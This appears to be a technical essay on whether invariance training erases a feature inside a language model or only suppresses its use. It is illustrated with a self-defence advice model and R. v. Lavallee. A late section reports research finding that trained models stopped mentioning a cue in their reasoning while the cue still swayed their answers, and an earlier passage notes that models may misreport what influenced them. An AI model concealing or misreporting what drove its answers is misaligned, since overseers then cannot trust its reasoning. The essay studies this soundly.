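# Whether invariance training erases a feature from a model or only stops the model from using it

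## The question, the methods and a legal example

Machine-learning models respond to some properties of their input that their designers consider morally or legally irrelevant. A hiring model may score the same application differently for a woman and a man, and a comment filter may react to the name of a religion. Designers can try to stop this in two broad ways. *Invariance training* trains the model to give the same answer whether or not the property is present. *Concept erasure* removes the property from the model's internal calculations. The two methods can produce models that give the same answers but differ internally, which matters if the designers later decide that the property should have counted.

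### A model that advises on self-defence

Suppose a legal-aid office builds a language model to advise on self-defence claims. A lawyer types in a summary of a killing, and the model returns the probability that the claim will succeed. Many summaries mention earlier violence by the dead person against the defendant. This earlier violence is a *feature* of the input, a property that the model may register and use. The designers make a *relevance judgment* that only the danger at the moment of the killing should count, and they train the model to disregard what happened before.

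Canadian designers could have defended that judgment in the 1980s. A person who killed intentionally and pleaded self-defence had to have reasonably feared death or serious injury. Judges had added a requirement that the danger be imminent. Morris and Pilon (1990) point out in *The Battered Wife Defence* that the relevant section of the Criminal Code did not contain this requirement. Shaffer (1990) argued in *R. v. Lavallee: A Review Essay* that these tests assumed a single, unusual confrontation and suited recurrent, escalating violence poorly. A jury might well hear about past beatings, but this evidence did little to help a defendant who had killed between beatings.

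The Supreme Court of Canada changed the law in *R. v. Lavallee* on 3 May 1990. Lyn Lavallee, aged 22, shot her partner Kevin Rust in the back of the head in August 1986 as he left the room. He had beaten her that night and, by her account to the police, had said he would kill her once their guests left. Between 1983 and 1986 she had gone to hospital several times, once with a broken nose. The jury acquitted her, the Manitoba Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court restored the acquittal. It held that a battered woman's fear can be reasonable before an assault is underway, and that expert evidence on the effects of battering was relevant and necessary.

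Justice Bertha Wilson's reasons matter for the model as much as the result does. Wilson wrote that a battered woman may be able to predict an attack before the first blow, even when an outsider could not. She also wrote that being battered does not by itself entitle anyone to an acquittal. Earlier violence therefore changes how a court should read a threat, which is more complicated than adding a fixed number of points in the defendant's favour. Parliament wrote the change into the Code in 2012. According to the Department of Justice Canada's guide for practitioners, *Bill C-26 (S.C. 2012 c. 9)*, courts must now consider the history of the relationship, including any prior use or threat of force, and imminence is one factor among several.

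If the advice model had existed in 1985, its advice would have been out of date five years later. Its designers could have corrected it more or less easily depending on whether their training had erased the feature or only stopped the model from using it.

### Layers, activations and probes

A language model splits a text into words or pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, using adjustable numbers called *weights*. The lists a layer computes for a text are its *activations*, and together they form the model's *representation* of the text at that layer. The final activations determine the answer. During training, a program compares the model's answers with the desired ones, expresses the error as a single number, the *loss*, and adjusts all the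 weights slightly to reduce it.

Nobody assigns meanings to the activations, so a researcher who wants to know whether layer 20 registers earlier violence has to test for it. The usual tool is a *probe*. The researcher runs, say, two thousand case summaries through the model, half of them involving earlier violence, and saves the activations at layer 20. A small classifier then learns to tell the two halves apart from the saved activations alone, and the researcher checks it on new summaries. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A stronger probe may itself be a small neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what activations contain, much of it grammatical. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,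 2021) points out that someone must choose the property in advance. This limit matters a great deal in legal cases, because designers who had never thought of earlier violence as a separate feature would not have probed for it.

Both the training methods and the tests rely on *counterfactual pairs*, two inputs that are alike except for the feature in question. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier for toxic comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. Those sentences differ by one word, but a history of beatings is spread through a case file, in hospital records, neighbours' statements and the defendant's own words to the police. Removing it means editing all of these, which may also change other facts of the case. Results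 from word-swapping experiments therefore need some caution when the feature is a legal fact.

Garg and colleagues add that some pairs, which they call asymmetric, should not receive equal answers. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a filter that treats them alike is wrong. After 1990 many of the self-defence pairs were also asymmetric, although the pairs themselves had not changed.

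### How designers make a model disregard a feature

The simplest method is *counterfactual data augmentation*. Designers add the altered member of each pair to the training data with the same label as the original, so the advice model is trained on the same verdict with and without the beatings. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that a bias score for the words "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08 after further training of BERT, a widely used text model, on data balanced in this way. The score is based on BERT's outputs, the probabilities it gives to missing words, so the drop doesn't show what happened in the layers underneath.

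An *output-level penalty* adds a term to the loss that grows with the gap between the model's outputs on the two members of a pair. A *penalty on activations* makes the same comparison at an inner layer. *Adversarial training* alternates between training a probe to read the feature and training the network to make that probe fail. *Linear erasure* can leave the weights unchanged. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a linear probe reads the feature along certain directions. Linear erasure removes the differences along those directions while the model runs.

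### Five meanings of "still represents"

After any of these treatments, someone may ask whether the advice model still represents earlier violence. The question has at least five meanings:

- *Linearly readable*: a linear probe can tell from some layer's activations whether the summary contains earlier violence.
- *Readable by a stronger probe*: some more complex classifier can tell, whether or not a linear one can.
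- *Used*: some part of the network computes differently because of the feature, in a way that affects what the model goes on to do.
- *Quickly restored*: a little retraining makes the feature affect the advice again.
- *Describable*: the model can state in words how two cases differ when one contains earlier violence and the other does not.

A linear probe can miss a feature that is still readable, as a toy layer with two activations shows. Both activations are +1 or both are −1 when there was earlier violence, and they have opposite signs when there was none, with all four combinations equally common. No weighted sum separates the two groups, so a linear probe trained in the usual way ends up giving every case a 50 per cent probability of earlier violence. A probe that multiplies the two numbers is always right. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.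 As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of the method, it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

A feature can also be readable from a model without being used by it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from those networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where a constant guess scores 50, and about as accurately as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. The advice model would also start from a pretrained language model, so its designers should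 expect earlier violence to be readable inside it even if the legal training doesn't require that information. The comparison is loose, since the networks were small and tense usually shows in a single verb.

Equal answers on a pair also do not prove that the model ignores the feature. One part of the advice model might raise the probability for a defendant with good reason to fear the dead man, and a later part might lower it by the same amount, so the lawyer would see no difference. To detect this, researchers intervene on the activations. In *directional ablation* they remove the component along one direction while the model runs and check whether the answers change. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes a similar test on cues in a prompt that pull a model towards a particular answer. Pushing activations one way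 along a "bias direction" strengthened the pull, and pushing them the other way weakened it. The intervention did little damage elsewhere: on questions without the cue, accuracy stayed at 94 to 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent after an equally strong push in a random direction. These results are much better evidence that a model uses a feature than a probe's accuracy is.

How easily retraining restores a feature's role is a separate question from whether a probe can detect the feature. Layer 20 might represent the beatings perfectly while later layers have lost whatever connected them to the reasonableness of the defendant's fear. Retraining would then be slow even though a probe succeeds. A linear probe might also fail at layer 20 even though a few dozen corrected cases would be enough to restore the feature's use, because earlier layers still compute it and retraining can connect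 it to the answer by another route.

Describing a feature in words is separate from everything else on the list. A model that outputs only a probability cannot describe anything, however heavily it relies on earlier violence. A chatbot trained to disregard the beatings when giving advice may still summarise them accurately when a lawyer asks how two files differ. It may also misreport whether they affected its advice. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat agreement between a model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour as something developers have to train for, which would be unnecessary if the two matched automatically.

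### Why the feature never leaves the text

Changing the network does not change the case summary, so a lawyer or a new model can still find the broken nose there. Garg and colleagues tested one method that does change the input, which they call blindness. It replaces every identity word with a placeholder before the text reaches the classifier. They warn that a model may still discriminate through other words associated with the missing one. That risk is larger when a history of violence is spread across a file.

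The *data processing inequality* is the result in information theory that no calculation on a text can produce more information about a feature than the text already held. Information about the beatings can therefore only stay the same or shrink as it moves up through the layers. If an operation removed every trace of them from the whole representation at layer 20, later layers could not reconstruct them from what was left. But the inequality only sets an upper limit, which holds whether a layer keeps all of the information or none of it, so it does not by itself establish that a trained model retains the feature.

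There is now a stronger result for language models. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) observed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two sentences share the same activations, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models meet this condition with probability one, both at random initialization and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Their algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, without an error and in 28 seconds on average.

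So if the designers of the advice model use counterfactual data augmentation, the two members of a pair will almost certainly still produce different activations, even when the advice is identical. The proof assumes a standard loss and ordinary training, so it does not necessarily cover every added penalty, or deliberate edits to the activations such as linear erasure.

This argument is too broad to establish that nothing is ever erased. A probe powerful enough to reconstruct the whole file and then look for beatings would succeed on nearly any model, so its success would reveal little about what the network had computed. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the strongest available probe to measure information, but they recognise that the same reasoning makes the measurement close to trivial. They conclude that the field needs a formal account of how easily a property can be extracted.

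Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In the classical sense, it contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. They therefore measure information relative to a stated class of predictors, by how much the lowest average loss achievable within the class falls when the predictors can see the activations. The data processing inequality fails for this measure because computation can create *usable* information. Much of what a neural network does is turn text in which a feature is hard to read into activations in which it is easy to read.

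A feature can be called *erased* when the model no longer computes it in a form that a stated class of probes can read. For linear probes, this condition is called *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe predicts the feature better than a constant guess. A feature is *suppressed* when it no longer affects the model's answer but is still encoded inside the model.

Researchers disagree about which of these conditions each method produces and which one designers should want. Some think output-level training only stops the model from using a feature and leaves it encoded inside. Others think this training also weakens the encoding, so designers lose more than they intended. Advocates of erasure argue that equal answers are not enough and that designers must remove the feature directly from the representation. Critics reply that a stronger probe or further training can often recover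 the supposedly erased feature.

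## The view that output-level training only stops a feature from being used

When designers train a model on its outputs, they specify the answers and let training determine how the model computes them. On one view, the model keeps the feature and merely stops acting on it. The advice model would still represent the beatings at layer 20, and training would only have cut the connection between that layer and the probability shown to the lawyer. This would be suppression, not erasure, so designers who changed their minds after *Lavallee* would still have the feature to reconnect.

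This view is plausible mainly because the models are pretrained. A pretrained language model has learned to recognise violence from a vast amount of text, and it uses that ability for other tasks, such as summarising a file or working out who injured whom. Losing the ability would make the model worse at those tasks. To give equal advice on both members of a pair, the model only has to stop using the ability when it gives advice, which is a much smaller change.

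### Three ways of training a classifier to disregard identity words

Garg and colleagues tried three procedures on the same task, so their study helps show what output-level training does and does not specify. They trained small convolutional networks to detect toxic comments, using about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia. The training procedures covered 35 terms from a list of 50 identity terms. The researchers held back another 12, all single words, to test whether the effect would extend to identities not covered in training.

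*Blindness* replaces each listed word with a placeholder, so both members of a pair become the same text and must receive the same answer. The view does not apply to this method, because the information that distinguished them never enters the network.

*Counterfactual augmentation* gives both comments the same label, but the loss scores each one separately, so the network's answers become equal only to the extent that it fits both.

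*Counterfactual logit pairing* adds an output-level penalty. The network first computes a number g(x), called the logit, and a fixed function then converts it into a probability f(x) between 0 and 1. The total loss is:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ mean |g(x) − g(x′)|

Both sums run over the training comments. J is the ordinary error of the prediction f(x) against the label y. The second sum adds up, for each comment x, the mean difference in logits between x and its altered versions x′, although in practice Garg and colleagues drew one altered version at random each time. The designers choose λ, which sets how much equal answers count relative to correct ones.

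The table gives the average difference in predicted probability between a non-toxic comment and its altered versions, along with each model's toxicity score for one harmless sentence.

| Procedure | Gap, training words | Gap, held-back words | Score for "Some people are gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 |
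| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 |

Logit pairing almost closed the gap for the training words, including on some pairs that should have received different answers. Augmentation barely narrowed it, and on a separate set of artificial non-toxic sentences the gap grew from 0.180 to 0.226. None of the procedures made the classifier noticeably worse at its main task. Blindness raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61, because the classifier had learned to associate the placeholder with toxicity.

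The results on the held-back words give the view some support. A network that had lost the whole notion of identity should have treated new identity words alike too, and these networks mostly did not, which suggests they had learned to disregard particular words. But a small network trained on one task may never have had a general notion of identity to lose, so the result is weaker evidence about a large language model.

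Augmentation can also fall short because annotators guess at the context of what they rewrite, a problem that matters more for case files than for single words. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) considers a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine reviewers in ten are sincere and the rest are sarcastic. A sincere reviewer who likes the product writes warmly, but so does a sarcastic one who dislikes it, and a sarcastic reviewer who likes it writes in a neutral tone. An annotator who assumes that a warm review is sincere, because most are, will write a negative version of it and never a neutral one. Training then doesn't teach the classifier to treat the neutral version the same way. Mouli and colleagues proved that this kind of guessing generally produces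 a weaker invariance than the designers intended, and they recommend that annotators consider all the likely contexts.

Someone who edits the beatings out of a case file faces the same problem. They might assume that the couple otherwise got on well, and never write a version in which the man made threats for years without hitting anyone. The advice model could then keep using a history of threats in files of that kind, in which case its designers would have failed even to suppress the feature.

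Even when the pairs are good and the penalty works, the logit-pairing loss depends on the inner layers only through the logits. Two networks that compute the same logits therefore have the same loss at any λ, even if one represents identity clearly at every layer but the last and the other never represents it. The objective thus permits suppression and erasure equally.

Output-level training adjusts the weights in every layer, including the inner ones. The starting weights affect which of the networks permitted by the objective training produces, and a very small network can show how.

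### An illustration with two weights

In this invented example, let z be 1 if a case summary mentions earlier violence and 0 if it does not. The feature is multiplied by an *encoder weight* v to give a single activation, h = vz, which is multiplied by an *output weight* w to give the logit, g = wh = wvz. The members of a counterfactual pair differ only in z, so as long as both weights are positive, their logits differ by wv, and the penalty equals this difference.

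The penalty is zero if either weight is zero, but the activation differs between the two cases. If w is 0 and v is not, the activation still encodes whether there was earlier violence, but that information doesn't affect the output. If v is 0, the activation is 0 for every summary, so no probe could recover that information from it.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the penalty. The effect of changing w is proportional to v, and the effect of changing v is proportional to w, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. A step of size s replaces v with v − sw and w with w − sv. Squaring the new weights and subtracting shows that each step multiplies w² − v² by 1 − s². If the steps are small, this factor is almost exactly 1, so w² − v² stays nearly constant throughout training.

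That constant determines the outcome. Suppose v starts at 1 and w at 0.5. Then v² exceeds w² by 0.75 throughout training, so v can never reach zero. Training stops when w reaches zero, which leaves v at the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. The encoder has kept most of its response to the feature. If the starting values are reversed, training ends with v at 0 and w at about 0.87. The output layer would still respond to the feature, but the encoder no longer supplies it.

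A pretrained model with a new output layer resembles the case that starts with the larger encoder weight. Developers who adapt such a model to a task like predicting verdicts often keep its layers and add an output layer with small random weights. The encoder already represents violence strongly, but the new layer gives it little weight. If w started at 0.05 instead of 0.5, v would fall only from 1 to 0.999. The strongest theoretical argument for the view is therefore that training removes the dependence on the feature where it is weakest, which in a newly adapted model is usually at the output.

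The conservation law also holds for more than two weights. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved a version for networks of any depth, provided that each unit either passes its input on unchanged or scales it differently above and below zero, as many common units do. For every inner unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient descent, exactly so if the steps are infinitely small.

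The theorem also limits the argument. Du and colleagues wanted to explain why layers tend to stay similar in size during training. If all the weights start small, the differences between layers also start small and stay small. In the two-weight example, this corresponds to v and w being equal. The penalty then shrinks both at the same rate, so the encoder loses the feature as fast as the output layer does. The argument is therefore good for a pretrained encoder with a new output layer, but much weaker for a network trained from scratch or a chatbot that keeps its original output layer.

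The example also leaves out a good deal:

- The ordinary task loss acts on the same weights. If other parts of the task need the feature, it will hold v up.
- Many training programs apply *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero. It would go on shrinking v after w had reached zero, unless something else needed v.
- Popular optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight. If both weights moved by equal amounts, v − w would stay constant instead, and v would end at 0.5 rather than 0.87.
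- A real model has thousands of activations per layer and many routes from the text to the answer, so training may weaken the feature on some routes and not on others.

In at least one real network, the change reached the encoder. The classifiers of Garg and colleagues take in each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. After training, the researchers compared the embeddings of identity words using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.25 (about 75 degrees apart) without any intervention and 0.87 (about 30 degrees) after logit pairing with λ = 5. Even when the researchers applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, the similarity reached 0.81.

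A defender of the view can point out that 30 degrees is still enough for a probe to tell many words apart. Erasure is also easy in this example, because the embedding of "Muslim" does little in this task except identify the word. Erasing the beatings from the advice model would be harder, because they appear in a case file through words such as "hospital" and "broken", which the model has to use for other purposes. Still, the result rules out the simplest form of the view, in which a penalty on outputs affects only the last layers.

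### Image networks trained on altered pictures

Researchers working on images found evidence for this view several years before anyone tested it in large language models. Object-recognition models are usually trained on altered copies of each picture, with the same label, so that their answers do not depend on the angle or the lighting. This is the same procedure as counterfactual augmentation, with the alteration as the irrelevant feature. In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) asked whether this training also makes the models' inner layers invariant.

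They trained a network of nine convolutional layers on small photographs, with geometric distortions and changes in contrast and brightness. For 10,000 test pictures, they then compared each layer's activations for the original with those for an altered copy. Their invariance score is 1 if the activations are identical, and 0 if they differ as much as the activations for two different pictures do on average.

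After ordinary augmentation, the network classified 91.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but its inner layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels. The researchers then trained a second network with a penalty on differences between the activations for altered copies of the same picture. The penalty applied at every layer, with ten times as much weight on the top layer as on the bottom one. Invariance now increased with depth, except at the final layer, where the researchers suspect that the need to separate the categories dominated. Accuracy was 92.2 per cent, so the added invariance did not reduce it.

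This is what the view would predict, since inner layers became invariant only when the loss included a term for them. The comparison with the advice model is loose, though, because rotating a picture changes nearly every pixel, while editing a case file changes only some of the words. Hernández-García and colleagues also trained without weight decay, and weight decay might have removed differences that were not needed for the answer.

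### Language models trained on outputs or on activations

The most direct test in language models concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Pres and colleagues describe it as a failure of invariance, because a user's opinion changes the model's answer to a factual question when it should not. The opinion is therefore an irrelevant feature in the sense used here, and the same question with and without the opinion forms a counterfactual pair.

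Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models in two ways on pairs of prompts. Each pair consists of a plain question, which they call the clean prompt, and a wrapped prompt, which adds a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer. For example, the user might say they like option A when option A is that 2 + 2 makes 5.

Their output-level method is *bias-augmented consistency training*, or BCT. Before training, the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers save its answer, y. They then train the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. With p for the probability that the model assigns to y, the loss is:

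BCT loss = −log p(y | wrapped prompt)

This closely resembles counterfactual augmentation, except that the label comes from the model itself. The loss depends only on the model's output text.

*Activation consistency training*, or ACT, compares activations instead:

ACT loss = mean of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

h is the list of activations from the model in training, and h₀ is the list from the model before training. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. The mean is taken over all layers and over the words that both versions of the prompt share at the end. An attempt to match activations at every position had made training unstable. ACT does not use the model's answer.

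The researchers had some reason to expect this to work. In a preliminary experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they copied the clean activations into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the user's suggestion from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying the activations at a single layer raised it only to 65 per cent.

They then trained five models with each method and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

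| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT and ACT worked about equally well in the four Gemma models. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on ordinary questions also barely changed, from 65.9 per cent before training to 66.0 after BCT and 66.5 after ACT, so a user would have had trouble telling the two trained versions apart.

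Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with each method while tracking the other method's loss. ACT, which trains on activations, barely lowered the BCT loss. BCT, which trains on outputs, made the model's answers to paired prompts more similar but increased the distance between the activations. That distance should have fallen if matching the outputs also matched the activations, so this result is the best evidence for the view in a language model.

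### Why activation distance is not a probe

The result is weaker than it appears, because the distance between activations does not measure whether the cue is readable from them. Distance adds up differences in every direction. If the activations for a pair differ by 1 along the direction that encodes the user's opinion and by 1 along an unrelated direction, the squared distance is 2. If training then reduces the first difference to 0.1 and increases the second to 2, the squared distance doubles to about 4, although the model has nearly lost the opinion along the direction that used to encode it. Conversely, ACT could make each pair very close but leave a tiny difference that is the same in every pair, and a linear probe could read the cue from it perfectly.

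The ACT loss is also hard to interpret because it compares the activations of the model in training on the wrapped prompt with those of the *untrained* model on the clean prompt. If BCT shifts all of the model's activations, on clean and wrapped prompts alike, this loss will rise even if the trained model's activations on the two prompts are no further apart than before.

A proper test would train a probe to detect the user's opinion before and after BCT. Most of the tools already exist. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) takes the average activations on prompts where a model gave in to a cue, subtracts the average on prompts where it resisted, and uses the resulting direction as a probe. On question sets not used to find the direction, the probe's chance of ranking a random case of giving in above a random case of resisting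 averaged between 0.69 and 0.82 across five chat models, where guessing would give 0.5. But this probe separates giving in from resisting rather than detecting the cue, and the paper applied it to ordinary chat models that had not undergone BCT.

The same study also gives a reason to doubt this view. Four of the five models gave in to cues less than 5 per cent as often before they were trained as chat models as they did afterwards, and the cues left a much weaker trace in their activations. In OLMo 2, whose training stages are published, most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The share of questions on which a cue changed a correct answer rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent in that stage, and by the end of it the direction inside the model was already close to its final form. In this case, training on outputs strengthened a feature well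 inside the network, and there is no obvious reason why it could not also weaken one there.

### Where the output-level correction takes place

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of losses in Gemma 3 4B and added two more methods that match internal quantities. One matches attention weights, and the other matches intermediate activations inside the layers. Training with each of the three internal methods reduced the losses of the other two, but training with BCT again did not reduce any of the three.

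BCT hardly worked on the version of the model used in this replication. They measured how much more often the model chose an answer when the user suggested it. On held-out prompts, BCT reduced this difference only from 0.436 to 0.418, while ACT reduced it to 0.021. On MMLU, BCT did not reduce it at all. Their loss curves therefore come from a model that was still following the cue, so they can't show what happens inside a model that output-level training has made invariant. The original run is better evidence on this point because BCT had a clear effect in it.

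Gautam and colleagues also investigated where the changes act. For each method, they calculated the average shift that training produced in the activations and added it to the untrained model. They then subtracted the resulting change at a later middle layer. This removed almost all of the effect on the answer, for BCT as well as for the internal methods. BCT had therefore changed something that passes through the middle of the network, rather than only cutting a connection just before the output. Irpan and colleagues adjusted only the attention components, which are present in every layer, so they could not have trained the output layer alone.

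This is compatible with a version of the view in which training also changes the encoder. BCT might add a correction in the middle layers that counteracts the effect of the user's opinion, while the opinion is still represented beside it. Gautam and colleagues found that the shift from BCT differed in direction from the shifts produced by the internal methods, and was partly opposite to them in a deeper layer. That is consistent with a separate correction, but it does not show that the opinion remains readable.

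It is uncertain whether any of this applies to the advice model. A user's opinion about a quiz question is usually in its own sentence, and deleting that sentence gives a perfect clean prompt, but someone has to write the clean version of a self-defence file. The opinion is also irrelevant to every question in the test, while the beatings are relevant to many other questions a lawyer might ask the same model.

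### When a model stops mentioning the feature

A model's written reasoning provides a different kind of evidence. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used BCT to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, with a plausible but irrelevant argument for a wrong answer as the cue. They then tested the models on difficult exam questions with six kinds of cue, including the one used in training. When adding a cue still switched the answer to the suggested one, the models mentioned the cue in their reasoning substantially less often after BCT than before. This held for the training cue and, on average, for the other five.

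The models must still have registered the cue in these cases, because it changed their answers. Imran and colleagues attribute the models' failure to mention it to the training target. BCT trains the model to reproduce an answer to the clean prompt, which doesn't mention the cue, so any mention counts as an error. They also tried a method that rewards the model only for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, and doesn't constrain the rest of the response. This method reduced the influence of unfamiliar cues at least as much as BCT did, and the models largely continued to mention them.

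This supports the general principle behind the view, that training mainly changes the things the loss depends on. The cue was still affecting the answer, so this is not an example of suppression as defined here. Likewise, if the legal-aid office's advice model stopped mentioning the beatings after training, its designers could not conclude that it had lost that information, or even that it had stopped using it.

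## The view that output-level training also weakens the feature inside the model

The opposing view is that training on outputs also weakens the feature inside the model. Gradient descent adjusts every layer, and once the answer no longer depends on earlier violence, the legal training does nothing to keep the inner layers computing that feature. If this is right, designers who changed their minds after *Lavallee* would find the feature weaker, and reconnecting layer 20 to the output would restore less than they had hoped.

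An output-level penalty stops changing the model once the paired answers agree. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to explain why the feature's encoding would weaken before that point, or what would keep weakening it afterwards.

### When the encoder gives way first

In the two-weight example, the smaller weight reaches zero first. With a pretrained encoder, that is usually the output weight, so the encoder keeps the feature. Unequal learning rates can reverse this order. Suppose training changes the encoder weight v at rate a and the output weight w at rate b. Then v²/a − w²/b stays constant. If v starts at 1 and w at 0.5, the encoder weight reaches zero first whenever a is more than four times b. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for similarly small networks and finds that the sizes of the layers' starting weights and their learning rates determine how much training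 changes the network's features.

Developers who fine-tune a pretrained model rarely favour the encoder in this way. They usually give the pretrained layers the same learning rate as the new output layer or a lower one, and some freeze them. This route therefore matters mostly for networks trained from scratch and for features that a pretrained model encodes only faintly. The encoding is probably not faint for a beating described in plain words, but it might be for a pattern of threats that a reader has to piece together from neighbours' statements.

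### Interference with the model's other outputs

A feature can also weaken because it interferes with other things the model computes. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a small network that compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs all 16. Each number is a feature that is usually absent. They used no weight decay and penalised the network for reconstructing one feature, B, while it continued to reconstruct the other 15.

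When the encoder was frozen, a linear probe could still detect B from the four hidden numbers. It scored 0.867, meaning it ranked a random input containing B above one without it 86.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. When the encoder could learn as fast as the output layer, the size of B's encoder weights fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023 and the probe's score fell to 0.511. In these networks, B started on the same axis as another feature, but B also weakened when the two started at right angles.

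To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues took networks that had already stopped reporting B, unfroze the encoder and trained them further in three ways.

| Further training | Size of B's encoder weights | Linear probe | Tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present in some inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
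| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Most of the damage came from training the *other* outputs. Four hidden numbers have to carry 16 features, so B's presence disturbs the remaining predictions without helping them. Samanta and colleagues proved a simple version of this. If v is B's contribution to the hidden layer, then:

loss on the other outputs = loss without B + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

Here σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden layer. The last term is zero only along directions that do not affect those outputs, so gradient descent shrinks B along every other direction. The proof assumes that the rest of the network is fixed and that B is independent of the other features.

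In real case files, earlier violence is correlated with injuries, fear and calls to the police. Counterfactual augmentation removes this correlation from the training set by including every file once with the beatings and once without. Legal fine-tuning could then weaken a feature that pretraining had strengthened. The pressure to weaken it should be much milder in a language model, though, because a layer with thousands of activations has more room for features than a layer with four.

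B did not disappear even in the toy network. After training had reduced the linear probe to chance, a probe built from decision trees still scored 0.718. That score fell to 0.506 when the researchers added noise at a tenth of the hidden layer's original scale, so the remaining signal was small and fragile.

### Weight decay and the time it needs

Weight decay is a more general mechanism that would support this view, because it keeps shrinking the encoder weight after the output weight reaches zero. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) gives exact equations for training with weight decay, and these equations describe 12,751 combinations of weights in one image network.

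The important question for designers is how long this takes. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analysed changes to the weights that leave every training prediction the same. Changing the encoder weight does exactly this once the output weight is zero. Weight decay is then the only force acting, and the number of steps needed is roughly:

steps ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) × log(starting size / final size)

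η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay, and β is the momentum, the share of each update carried over from the previous one. Kim proved this for linear models trained on all the data at every step. In a small nonlinear network learning modular addition, the delay before the network generalised also grew in almost exact proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

Without momentum, for example, weight decay would halve an unused weight in about 14,000 steps in an image network trained from scratch with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. In a language model fine-tuned with η = 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, halving the weight would take about 3.5 million steps, and after 5,000 steps it would have shrunk by only 0.1%. Kim's theory does not cover AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, but AdamW also shrinks each weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, so the estimate should be about right. Weight decay can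 therefore weaken an unused feature over a long training run, but would barely weaken it during a short fine-tuning run.

Weight decay may have no such effect under *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Decay then shrinks the added matrices, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state.

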